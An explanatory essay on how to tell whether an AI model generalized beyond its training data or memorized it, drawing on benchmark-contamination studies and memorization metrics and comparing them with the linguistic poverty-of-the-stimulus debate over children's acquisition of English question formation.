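# How to show that an AI model generalized beyond its training data rather than memorized it

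## Memorizing, generalizing and being in the training data

In machine learning, generalization means correct performance on items that were not in a model's training data. Memorization means that the model can produce an item only because that item was in the training data. A language model can do well on a test either way, and the answers may look identical. The difference matters to anyone who uses test scores to predict how a model will handle new problems, or who hopes that its good behavior will carry over to situations it was never trained on. Linguists have argued for about fifty years over whether children know more grammar than the speech they hear could have taught them, which is much the same question.

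SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. For one task, from the web framework Django, those tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task anyway. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model's written reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are Django version numbers.

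The model could hardly have worked out that name by reasoning about the bug, so it presumably learned it in training. The name appears in both the repair and Django's release notes, so the model may have learned it from the notes without seeing the repair. In a separate check, OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2 about a Django login function. The prompt gave the task's number and a hint that the function should make no database query when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 answered with the exact condition that Django's developers had added, which makes the function return early if the username *or the password* is missing. A competent programmer could get the username check from the hint, but the password check is much harder to explain unless the model had seen it in training.

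If the model had instead written a correct repair without reciting anything, the code alone could not show whether it had seen the answer during training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later withdrew that recommendation for an unrelated reason, because the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

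### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). Midtraining does the same with a smaller body of selected, higher-quality text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using examples of good replies, pairs of replies marked better and worse, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

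The amount of data differs greatly between training stages. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the amounts for Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data. The pretraining data is 6 terabytes of text, and the midtraining data is 250 gigabytes. Post-training adds about 2 million example exchanges, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

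The responses the model wrote to those 169,000 prompts during training are also training data, although no human wrote them. A model that has attempted some type of puzzle ten thousand times, with a score after each attempt, has practiced it even if the web contains no solution to any such puzzle. *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on a single problem with a checkable answer dramatically improved a model's mathematical reasoning. Apart from that problem, the model learned in that stage only from its own output and the scores. So the fact that nobody has published something does not establish that it was missing from the training data.

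### Four ways to be in the data

The clearest case of a test question being in the training data is a verbatim copy. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data and found exact duplicates of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error. A correct answer to one of the duplicated puzzles is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model had trained on that puzzle.

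A training item can also be a semantic duplicate, which is worded differently from the test item but teaches the learner to solve it. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, contains the task "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure", with a reference solution that keeps its own stack of unfinished lists. In Olmo 3's midtraining text, Spiesberger and colleagues found a function that flattens nested lists by calling itself on every inner list. The two programs share almost no lines, but anyone who has learned one can pass the test for the other. Such pairs are common in real corpora. A training problem more general than the test problem also counts as a semantic duplicate if the same algorithm solves both.

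Automated searches for copied text mostly compare n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens, and they can't reliably tell whether a passage was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch, collected 50-token passages that the models could complete, deleted every exact occurrence of those passages and trained again. The new models still completed up to 40 percent of them. Each of these passages that the team looked up had a near-duplicate in the data that the filter had missed. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text sharing even five consecutive tokens with a passage, cut the share to about 1 percent. The passages that the models could still complete tended to be patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The team also produced the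 effect deliberately by fine-tuning models on many copies of a recent post, each with random tokens scattered through it. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, then completed the original word for word, though no copy contained more than a short piece of it intact.

Training data may also overlap with a test item more distantly, by showing the same procedure applied to other content. Barron and White trained small models on every sum and difference of two single digits except 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, got the withheld cases right in all 40 attempts. Three larger ones, the biggest with 10.6 million parameters, scored 98 percent overall but got none of the withheld cases right. From the same data, the smallest model learned something like a rule, while the larger ones learned a lookup table. The perfect score should be read with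 some caution because it is each model's best result during training, and the withheld cases counted toward that result. The smallest model also got no additions right on numbers up to 19, and Barron and White call its success narrow extrapolation within the training domain.

Finally, the training data may hold only indirect evidence. Direct evidence consists of examples of the construction, task or behavior in question. Indirect evidence consists of examples of other things that help a learner get it right. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) give a small-scale example in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. They wrote artificial grammars that build strings of symbols by applying nested rules, then trained a model on many strings from one grammar while leaving out a chosen string. Although no training example was that string or a rewording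 of it, the model's predictions of it improved, because various other strings used some of the same rules. Predictions improved most for left-out strings whose rules appeared often in other strings.

Whether evidence is direct depends on the question being asked. If the question is whether a model can add, 3+4=7 is direct evidence. The other strings of an artificial language are indirect evidence of whether the model can produce one particular string, but direct evidence of whether it has learned the language. Much of the dispute about children depends on which question is chosen.

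The Django login repair could be in a model's training data in all four senses. The repair is in a public code repository. Another project may have fixed the same fault in its own login function with different code. Thousands of unrelated functions return early when an input is missing. Even without all of those, ordinary Python code and database documentation would still help somewhat. People who disagree about whether "it was in the training data" may be using different senses of the phrase.

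### Two definitions of memorization

Researchers have defined memorization precisely in two main ways. One definition comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model produces *s* when it is prompted with *p* and always picks the most likely next token. For example, suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. The test requires one trained model and access to its training data.

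Prompting a model with the opening of a training text can miss memorization, because the model may recite the text only when the prompt is longer. In "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models", a model with 6 billion parameters reproduced 33 percent of the tested passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65 percent when prompted with 450.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, ask what would have happened without the text. Let *A* be the training procedure, *S* a random selection of the training documents, and *M* a score for how well the resulting model does on document *x*. Then

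mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* in *S*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* not in *S*]

where E stands for the average over many selections and training runs. In words: expected performance on *x* by models trained with *x*, minus expected performance by models trained without it. To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents, and measured how often each model predicted the next token of *x* correctly. Every document was then missing from roughly 300 of the 400 models, so one batch of models served for all documents at once.

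The extraction and counterfactual definitions can give different results for stock phrases. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use the opening "The murder was committed by" and the continuation "John Doe". If this sentence is in the training data and the model completes it, the model has memorized it by the extraction definition. But "John Doe" is the customary English placeholder name, so a model that never saw the sentence might well complete it the same way. The two averages in the formula are then nearly equal, and the counterfactual score is close to zero.

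Carlini and colleagues measured this problem by giving the same openings to GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, compared with 40 percent for the model that had trained on them. The 6 percent were mainly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment on another model and found similar material among the passages that model completed, especially software licenses.

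The extraction and counterfactual definitions agree about a fact that no rule could produce, such as a private person's telephone number. (The number in the illustration above is a poor example, since 555 is the usual prefix for fictional numbers and 6789 counts upward.) If the number appears in one document and the model completes it, the extraction definition counts it as memorized. The counterfactual definition does too, because models trained without the document guess each digit correctly about one time in ten, so a model that has memorized the number gets a per-digit score near 0.9.

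They also differ on facts that many documents repeat. No rule yields the name of France's capital either, but deleting one document that mentions Paris changes nothing, because thousands of others remain. Zhang and colleagues wanted this result because they were trying to separate rare details from common knowledge. In their news data, an announcement in capital letters from the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65, while formulaic articles about new stock options, each with a different company's name, scored about 0.04. But a low score can wrongly suggest that a model worked out a fact that it had seen in many documents. Testing whether the model worked it out requires deleting every text that states the fact, rather than a single document.

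The counterfactual definition also takes a lot of compute because it requires retraining, and Tiwari and colleagues propose a substitute that does not. Write P(*s* | *p*) for the probability that the model continues opening *p* with *s*, and P(*s*) for the average probability of *s* after openings drawn at random from the training data (5,000 per trial). A sequence counts as memorized if P(*s* | *p*) exceeds one threshold and the ratio P(*s* | *p*) / P(*s*) exceeds another. "John Doe" meets the first condition but should fail the second, because the name is fairly likely after many openings. A private telephone number is likely after only one opening, so its ratio is very high. On 50 passages of Wikipedia text, the ratio correlated with the counterfactual score at 0.71. On two families of larger models, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that count as memorized under the extraction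 definition did not count as memorized under the new one.

A low score does not necessarily mean that the model generalized. One low-scoring sequence was "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski". A model can't derive the name of a Watergate prosecutor from general principles, so the name must have appeared in its training data, probably many times. The metric separates continuations tied to one opening from continuations that are common anyway, and a common continuation can be either a widely repeated fact or the product of a rule. The results also depend on the chosen thresholds. Because the metric takes its openings from the original training text, Tiwari and colleagues have tested it at scale only on models without post-training.

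Ghosh and colleagues used artificial languages to show that the order in which a model memorizes strings can depend on the definition of memorization. They tracked when a model began to memorize three strings that differed in frequency. Using a fixed threshold for how well the model recalled a string, they found that it memorized the most frequent one first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. The counterfactual measure reversed the order, because the model could predict the frequent string quite well without ever training on it. Ghosh and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, under which memorization begins only when the model does better on a string than it ever would have without training on it. This is meant for cases like counting from 1 to 1,000, which a model can recite perfectly without having trained on that exact text.

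### Why one model can do both

Learners often memorize and generalize at the same time, though older learning theory treated the two as rivals. English speakers, for example, form "jumped" from "jump" by rule and store "went" as an exception. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) turns this example into a problem that can be solved mathematically. Each training item is a random point labeled plus or minus. For most items, the label follows a fixed rule based on which side of a hidden boundary the point lies. The remaining fraction, ε, are the facts, whose labels are set by coin toss. Nothing in the training data marks which items are which. The learner's errors on new points measure how well it has found the rule, and its errors on the coin-toss items measure how well it has stored the facts.

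A single learner with more capacity than the rule requires can both learn the rule and memorize facts well, though there is usually a trade-off. Penalizing large parameters often helps the learner with the rule but worsens its memory for facts, and only certain designs reach the best possible result on the rule while storing every fact. In an experiment with images, the trade-off was much smaller for deeper networks, which learn their own representation of the input.

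Barron and White, by contrast, found that no model of any size solved the withheld sums when they trained their models on the sums together with 50 capital cities. But a network with 10 million parameters can fit 196 sums without learning a rule, and Barron and White cite work by Maltoni and Ferrara in which a small model of the same general type did generalize on binary addition and multiplication. Barron and White's result is better read as a warning about very small training sets than as a general rule about language models. Ghosh and colleagues found that memorization and generalization overlap in time, since their models often reached their best performance on unseen strings only after they had begun to memorize some of the training strings. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) goes further and treats generalization as emerging from memorization.

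So a model may be able to solve a problem even if it has memorized the solution. GPT-5.2 may be able to write the Django login repair unaided, but because it can recite the repair, this particular task can't be used to test that.

### What a researcher can do

Inspecting the training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3, gives the most straightforward evidence that something was in it. If a search finds nothing, the strength of the evidence that it was absent depends on how thorough the search was. Most leading developers keep their training data private, so outside researchers can't search it.

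One way to check for memorization is to question the model. OpenAI's probes asked for the repair outright. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested 8 programming models on 19 benchmarks less directly, by making small changes to prompts that a human would ignore and looking for a sudden drop in performance. They reasoned that memorized answers break more easily than learned skills, but acknowledge that a sharp drop can also mean the model never had the skill.

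One can also change the training data and retrain the model, as Zhang and colleagues did 400 times per dataset. Only this method directly measures the difference that an item's presence in the data made, which is how memorization is defined, although influence functions try to estimate that difference by formula. Retraining requires access to the training data and enough computing power. OpenAI's audit also covered models from Anthropic and Google, but OpenAI could only ask those models questions.

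## The argument that children know more grammar than they hear

Linguists who study children have no complete record of what any child has heard, and they can't raise the same child twice on different sentences. They have had to argue mostly from which mistakes children make and which they don't. Their best-known argument, the poverty of the stimulus, holds that children know things about their language that they could not have learned from experience, so they must have contributed that knowledge themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky named the argument in 1980, but he had been using its standard example, English yes/no questions, since the 1960s. Nativists accept the conclusion, while empiricists think children can learn grammar by the same general methods they use to learn other things from experience.

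### Two rules for asking a question

English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary, a verb such as "is", "can" or "will", to the front. "The girl is tall" becomes "Is the girl tall?" A child who hears many such questions could settle on either of two rules:

- Front the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- Front the auxiliary of the main clause.

Both rules give the same question when a statement has only one auxiliary, but different questions when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary, as in "The boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". Fronting the first auxiliary gives "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", which is ungrammatical. Fronting the main-clause auxiliary gives "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse happy?"

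A child can apply the first-auxiliary rule using only the order of the words, but the main-clause rule requires the child to treat "the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse" as a single unit, the subject, and ignore the "is" inside it. Linguists call this second kind of rule structure-dependent. Chomsky claimed that children never try the first-auxiliary rule, even though it looks simpler, it fits most of the questions they hear, and a person might go through much of life without hearing a question that distinguishes the two rules.

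*Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (Crain and Nakayama, 1987) points out that a child who adopted the wrong rule would have trouble getting rid of it. Adults rarely correct children's grammar, and children mostly ignore the corrections they get. Hearing a correct question would show the child that this form is possible without ruling out the child's own form. Other overgeneralizations, such as "Who deaded my kitty cat?", begin at about age 3 and last until at least 7. So if children went through a first-auxiliary stage, researchers should be able to observe some of them in it.

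### Asking Jabba

Crain and Nakayama tried to do that with thirty children aged between 3 years 2 months and 5 years 11 months. One experimenter operated a doll of the Star Wars character Jabba the Hutt, while the other showed the child a picture and made a request such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". Each picture contained two possible referents, such as one sleeping dog and one awake, so that the relative clause was needed to identify which one was meant. After three simple warm-up questions, each child got six statements with a relative clause in the subject.

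The children produced 168 questions, of which 67 were ungrammatical. The younger half got 62 percent wrong and the older half 20 percent. In 39 of the errors the child used an extra auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" In another 15 the child broke off and started again, as in "Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?", and the remaining 13 were of other kinds. No child took the auxiliary out of the relative clause, the error that the first-auxiliary rule produces.

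The errors with an extra auxiliary are harder to interpret. The "is" at the front could be a copy of the main-clause auxiliary that the child forgot to delete from its old position. It could also be a copy of the "is" in the relative clause, in which case the child was applying half of the first-auxiliary rule. Or the child might have put "is" in front of the experimenter's sentence to mark it as a question. Five of the six test statements had "is" in both clauses, so the errors on those five fit all three explanations.

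Crain and Nakayama therefore brought back ten of the children about two weeks later and used statements with two different auxiliaries, such as "The boy who can see Mickey Mouse is happy". A child who copied the first auxiliary to the front would say "Can the boy who can see Mickey Mouse is happy?" They concluded that the children had either copied the main-clause auxiliary to the front or put "is" there. Three children clearly put "is" in front during the warm-up, with questions like "Is the boy can jump?" The follow-up was small, and several children refused to attempt some of the questions.

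A child who puts "is" in front of a repeated statement hasn't moved anything, which means many of the errors may be weak evidence of which rule the child has. The 101 correct questions are better evidence, because the first-auxiliary rule would not have produced them.

### Five things to establish

Linguists had stated the poverty of the stimulus argument in so many ways that its structure was hard to see. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, counted thirteen claims that writers had combined under that name, including that children learn quickly and that they hear many slips of the tongue. They picked out the version they considered strongest and wrote it as a deduction:

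1. Children learn their first language either from data alone, by general methods of learning, or with the help of inborn knowledge about language.
2. A child who learns from data alone can't learn anything for which the crucial evidence is missing.
3. Children do learn such things.
4. Therefore children have the help of inborn knowledge about language.

The deduction is valid, and its second line is true by definition. Pullum and Scholz grant the first line for the sake of argument, though they note that there may be positions in between. So the dispute is about the third line. To support that line with a real case, a linguist must show five things: what children learn, which sentences are supposedly missing from their experience, that anyone learning from data alone would need those sentences, that children do not encounter them, and that children acquire the knowledge anyway.

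An invented example shows how the five fit together. The phrase "by and large" has a structure unlike any other English phrase, so nobody could work out from the rest of English that it is grammatical. Suppose that someone who had never heard it nevertheless accepted "By and large, things are fine" and rejected "by and small". The missing sentences would be all those that contain the phrase. They would be indispensable for learning that it is grammatical, yet the speaker would know this without having heard them. No such speaker exists, but nativists think that English questions are a real case with the same form. Pullum and Scholz argue only that linguists haven't yet ruled out learning from data alone, not that children learn this way.

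### What children learn and which sentences are missing

Children learning English must learn that questions move the main-clause auxiliary to the front. Chomsky was more interested in a general principle, that the rules of every human language are structure-dependent. Pullum and Scholz object that no child ever needs to know a fact about all languages, and that assuming children know it begs the question. Nativists can reply that children don't learn the principle at all. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, quote Chomsky's view that the child's mind already contains the instruction to construct structure-dependent rules and ignore all others. On that view, the general principle explains how children arrive at the rule for English questions.

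The missing sentences are questions in which the fronted auxiliary is not the first auxiliary of the corresponding statement. These are not only yes/no questions. Pullum and Scholz include "How could anyone who was awake not hear that?", because the speaker has moved "could" in front of the "was" in the subject, and "If you don't need this, can I have it?", where "don't" comes first but stays where it is. Legate and Yang think the "How could anyone" questions probably count. They reject the "if" sentences, since a child who notices the boundary between the clauses can start afresh at "can I have it", which both rules produce. Counting more kinds of sentence as evidence makes it harder to maintain that children never hear any.

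### Whether the missing sentences are indispensable

Pullum and Scholz chose not to challenge the indispensability premise for English questions. They write that it is reasonable to assume that a learner must have evidence of this kind. But the two sides disagree most deeply about this premise, and it is also the one that changes most when the learner is a model.

Empiricists can object that indirect evidence may be enough, as Pullum and Scholz do in another case. The linguist John Kimball argued in 1973 that children know how to order three auxiliaries in a row, as in "may have been writing", although such strings are vanishingly rare. Pullum and Scholz reply that a child doesn't need to hear all three together. The child can learn from shorter sentences that "may" goes with a bare verb such as "have", "have" with a participle such as "been", and "been" with a form such as "writing". These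 facts are enough to build the whole string.

The same reasoning might work for questions. A child hears long phrases such as "the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse" in many of the same places as "he" or "the boy". If the child has also learned from "Is he happy?" that the auxiliary changes places with the subject, the child can form the correct question without ever having heard one like it.

Nativists reply that this account assumes what it should explain, because a child who states the rule in terms of subjects already thinks in terms of sentence structure. Lasnik and Uriagereka (2002), in *On the poverty of the challenge*, argue that empiricists still need to show, as a first step, exactly how a learner with no assumptions about how grammar is organized would arrive at the main-clause rule from examples of correct sentences.

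Lasnik and Uriagereka also argue, crediting the linguist Robert Freidin, that the supposedly decisive question rules out less than people think. A child who hears "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" can reject the rule "front the first auxiliary". But the question also fits "front any auxiliary", which would allow the ungrammatical version as well, and "front the first auxiliary after the first complete phrase". This last rule fails when the subject is made of two phrases. Given "The boys who are singing and the girls who are dancing will sit down", a child using it would skip the first phrase, front the second "are", and say "Are the boys who are singing and the girls who dancing will sit down?" Hearing the correct question would refute this rule too, but the child could then invent another. Lasnik and Uriagereka conclude that no amount of correct speech would be enough by itself.

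Legate and Yang similarly point out that simple questions fit infinitely many rules, not just two. One of their examples fronts the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. It works for "Alex is singing", where "is" is the second word, and for "The girl is tall", where it is the third. People find such a rule absurd, but a learner with no preferences among rules would have no reason to find it so.

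This does establish that a child needs an inductive bias, meaning something that makes the child prefer one rule over others that fit the same data. But any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules, so everyone who learns from examples needs such a bias. That need doesn't by itself show that the bias is specific to language. Pullum and Scholz give the example of household furniture. Children learn that sinks have faucets and dressers have drawers, and they come to believe without being told that dressers don't have faucets, but few people would explain this by inborn knowledge of furniture.

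Pearl's *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* states the conclusion more cautiously. If the data fit several hypotheses and children still reliably reach the correct one, they must have had some knowledge or ability before learning from those data. This knowledge or ability does not have to be inborn or specific to language.

One such general ability is noticing what speakers could say but never do. Suppose a child is comparing the main-clause rule with "front any auxiliary". If the second rule were right and speakers chose evenly between the two auxiliaries in a statement, half of their questions would begin with the wrong one. Each correct question is therefore twice as likely under the main-clause rule. After *k* such questions, the evidence favors that rule by a factor of 2^*k*, or 1,024 for ten questions. Pearl describes the general form of this reasoning, the Size Principle, as one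 modern way to rule out a rule that allows too much.

So a child can learn that a form is wrong without any correction. But the calculation works only if the child hears questions with two auxiliaries. "Is the girl tall?" is equally likely under both rules, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The child must also have already thought of the main-clause rule. Lasnik and Uriagereka want that explained, and they would say the Size Principle explains only how a child chooses among rules already under consideration.

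### Whether children learn the rule without hearing such questions

The linguist Geoffrey Sampson objects to the claim that children don't meet the evidence. He asks how a linguist can know a fact about English if no evidence for it is available. If the linguist found evidence in English speech, he argues, a child could have found it too. Lasnik and Uriagereka answer that linguists do experiments in which they make up a sentence that perhaps nobody has ever said and ask native speakers whether it is acceptable. A child doesn't do this. Pullum and Scholz also think the argument survives, provided it claims only that children lack adequate evidence, not that they have none. Evidence that a linguist can find by a long search may still be too rare for every child to come across.

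Only counting can settle how rare the relevant questions are. Pullum and Scholz found some in every body of text they looked at, but Legate and Yang replied that finding some examples doesn't show that children hear enough of them.

Pullum and Scholz also point out that if people hardly ever ask questions that distinguish the two rules, some adults could have the wrong rule without anyone noticing. Experiments like the one with Jabba largely settle this for the people they test, because the experimenter prompts them to ask such a question. But people might form the question correctly for a different reason from the one nativists propose.

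The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested an alternative explanation to Crain and Nakayama. Relative clauses usually contain background information that the listener already has, and children might avoid moving words out of background clauses. That rule would produce the right question for every sentence in the experiment. Crain and Nakayama proposed testing it with statements such as "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball", which doesn't assume that the listener already knows of particular boys. They guessed that young children would form the question correctly, but they had no data.

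Another explanation needs even less grammar. English speakers seldom say "who" directly before "watching", so a learner that tracks which words tend to follow which has a reason to avoid "the boy who watching". Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, point out that simple neural networks avoid the error by using surface patterns like this in their training data. In their own experiments, some children occasionally made the error. Crain and Nakayama's result is compatible with that, since an error that occurs in one question out of a hundred could easily be absent from 168. Crain and Nakayama's experiment is good evidence that young children rarely front the wrong auxiliary, but weaker evidence that they have the main-clause rule, and it can't show whether they were born with a preference for such rules.

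### The same argument about a model

The argument can also be made about a model that succeeds at something apparently missing from its training data. Barron and White's smallest arithmetic model, which solved the four problems withheld from training, is a convenient example because the experiment was so small.

| To establish | English questions | Single-digit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner learns | The main-clause auxiliary goes to the front | How to add and subtract single digits |
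| Which examples are missing | Questions in which the fronted auxiliary is not the statement's first | 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5 |
| Why they might be indispensable | Simpler questions fit the first-auxiliary rule equally well | The other sums fit a lookup table equally well |
| That the learner did not meet them | Estimates from recorded speech | The researchers left them out |
| That the learner succeeds anyway | 101 correct questions out of 168, and no first-auxiliary errors | The withheld cases correct in all 40 attempts |

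We already know that this network learned arithmetic from its training data, so its success shows that the four withheld cases weren't indispensable. Nobody would conclude that it had inborn knowledge of 5+7. The same facts would count as evidence of inborn knowledge in a child, because it is an open question whether a child relies on data alone, but in a model they count against the indispensability premise.

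The larger models were trained on the same data but failed on the withheld cases, so the smallest model's success came partly from its own inductive bias, which favored a rule over a lookup table. Researchers who study children can't make this comparison, because they have no group of children with a different inductive bias to raise on the same sentences.

When the learner is a model, researchers can in principle read everything it learned from. Chomsky said that nobody in his right mind would compile a complete record of a person's experience, although Pullum and Scholz thought such a record would be extremely useful. AI developers can keep one for a model if they also save the attempts it makes during reinforcement learning. They still have to decide which examples have to be missing from the record. If only exact copies of a programming task have to be missing, the indispensability premise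 is plainly false, because a model can learn the solution from semantic duplicates, so those have to be missing too. But if every example that helps at all has to be missing, including ordinary code, no model could learn to program, and there would be no success to explain.

Researchers can also retrain the model without chosen examples. They no longer have to estimate whether the learner encountered those examples, because they can test directly whether it needed them. If the retrained model can still do the task, the examples weren't necessary. If it can't, they were necessary for that kind of model with that amount of other data, though perhaps not for a different model.

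The conclusion also changes, from the claim that a child has some innate knowledge to the weaker claim that a model went beyond its examples. Showing that knowledge is innate requires ruling out every way of learning it from data, which is why the argument about children needs the indispensability premise. For a model, it is enough to show that a particular set of examples was missing and that the model succeeded without it. Barron and White's smallest model went beyond its examples when it answered 5+7, but it failed on larger numbers, so it had not learned addition in general. Like the child who fronts the right auxiliary, it gave answers that fit more than one rule.

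The weaker conclusion also doesn't identify the source of the model's contribution, which may be the design of the network, the training procedure, or other training data. A model that learns a new task from a few examples in post-training also draws on what it learned from an enormous amount of text in pretraining. In Pearl's terms, that knowledge is prior to the few examples, but it isn't innate.

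Something that wasn't copied may still have been learned from data. A child who says "may have been writing" without ever having heard those four words together may have learned every part of the phrase from other people's sentences. Likewise, a model that writes a program found nowhere in its training data may have learned each step from a different example. If its developers wanted a model without that ability, there would be no copies of the program to delete, but deleting the examples it learned the steps from might work.

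## Counting the evidence in speech to children

One of the five things a linguist has to establish is whether children hear the questions that distinguish the two rules, and counting can largely settle this. Chomsky's remark that a person might go through much of life without hearing such a question comes from a debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget, published in 1980. He added that someone could go through a vast amount of speech without finding an example, but he gave no figures.

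In *Response to Anderson*, Pullum (2009) calls questions such as "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse happy?" telltale sentences because they show which rule the speaker is using.

### The first finds

Sampson answered Chomsky in 1989 with a line from William Blake's "The Tyger", a poem many English schoolchildren know: "Did he who made the Lamb make thee?" Pullum and Scholz then searched a *Wall Street Journal* corpus containing roughly 23,000 questions. The 15th question was a telltale one, "How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" The 180th was a yes/no question, "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" (Pullum's 2009 letter lists this sentence as the 16th.) Pullum and Scholz found more in an Oscar Wilde play and in scripts of the television comedy *Mork & Mindy*.

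Pullum and Scholz also looked at speech to a child, a girl called Nina. CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and adults, includes 56 files of her, recorded when she was between 1 year 11 months and 3 years 3 months old. In one file, from when Nina was just over two, they found three telltale questions, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?"

From these searches they estimated that at least 1 percent of the questions in a typical corpus are telltale. To get a number per child, they used a study by Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who had recorded 42 children between the ages of 1 and 3. Hart and Risley estimated that by age 3 a child in a family on welfare hears 10 million words and a child in a professional family 30 million. Utterances averaged four words, and about 30 percent of what parents said to their children was questions. At those rates, a child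 who hears 10 million words would hear 2.5 million utterances, including 750,000 questions, of which 7,500 would be telltale. If the 1 percent estimate were ten times too high, the child would still hear 750 telltale questions.

The examples refute Chomsky's claim as he worded it. The figure of 7,500 is much weaker, because it applies a rate taken largely from a newspaper to speech addressed to toddlers. MacWhinney, in *Item-based Constructions and the Logical Problem*, objects that formal written English is weak evidence of what children hear. Pullum replied that a man said the sentence about the shareholders spontaneously to a reporter, and that the newspaper only has to contain a sample of what real people say. Such a sample can show that people use these questions, but not how often they use them with children.

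### Deciding what to count

"How fundamental are the changes these events portend?" has only one audible auxiliary, "are". Pullum and Scholz count this question because, on Chomsky's analysis, every clause has a place for an auxiliary, which appears as a form of "do" when no other auxiliary fills it. A child who followed that analysis and the first-auxiliary rule would say "How fundamental do the changes these events portend are?" But a child who notices only audible auxiliaries would form the question correctly under either rule, so hearing it would not help the child choose between them.

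In *Exploring the richness of the stimulus* (2002), Sampson searched 4.2 million words of everyday British speech, taken from conversations that volunteers chosen to represent the population had recorded over two days. He found no yes/no questions whose subject contained its own clause. He did find 22 clear yes/no questions after an "if" clause, such as "If I can eat them all tonight can I have them?", and another 23 questions that combined an "if" clause with a word like "what". The recordings therefore contain 0, 22 or 45 telltale questions, depending on the definition. Legate and Yang would count 0, since they exclude the "if" sentences.

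Sampson complained that nativists had never said which kind of speech or writing was supposed to lack the decisive sentences, or how few would be too few. Unless they specify both before anyone searches, they can dismiss each example as the wrong kind of sentence, and their opponents can widen the definition until they find one. A search of a model's training data has the same problem. A corpus may contain hundreds of semantic duplicates of a test question but no verbatim copy, so an auditor who decides what counts as a match after seeing the results can report either hundreds of matches or none.

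### All the Nina files

Legate and Yang went through all 56 of the Nina files, in which adults spoke 46,499 sentences, including 20,651 questions. Fourteen were telltale questions beginning with a word like "where" or "what", and none were telltale yes/no questions. In the files of another child, Adam, Legate had earlier found four telltale questions among 20,372 sentences, none of them yes/no questions.

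The file that Pullum and Scholz used has 4 of the 14 telltale questions, more than any other file. If it is of average length, about 830 sentences, its rate is around 0.5 percent of sentences, or 16 times the rate for the whole set. Three good examples from one session were enough to show that Nina sometimes heard such questions, but they were a very poor basis for estimating how often.

Even 14 is a generous count. Nine of the 14 Nina questions and 1 of the 4 from Adam's files are like "Where's the little red duck that Nonna sent you?", which has no audible auxiliary in its relative clause. Legate and Yang also have doubts about questions like "What's that you're drawing?", because a child might take "what" as the subject, in which case no auxiliary has moved past anything. Leaving out both groups reduces the total for the two children from 18 to 4, but counting "if" sentences would add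 10 to Nina's total.

### A yardstick for "enough"

Legate and Yang accepted that telltale questions exist and asked whether there are enough of them. Since nobody knows how many examples a child needs, they looked for a comparison. They reasoned that if children solve two problems at about the same age, each a choice between two options, and solve both by learning from examples, then the decisive examples for each should be about equally frequent.

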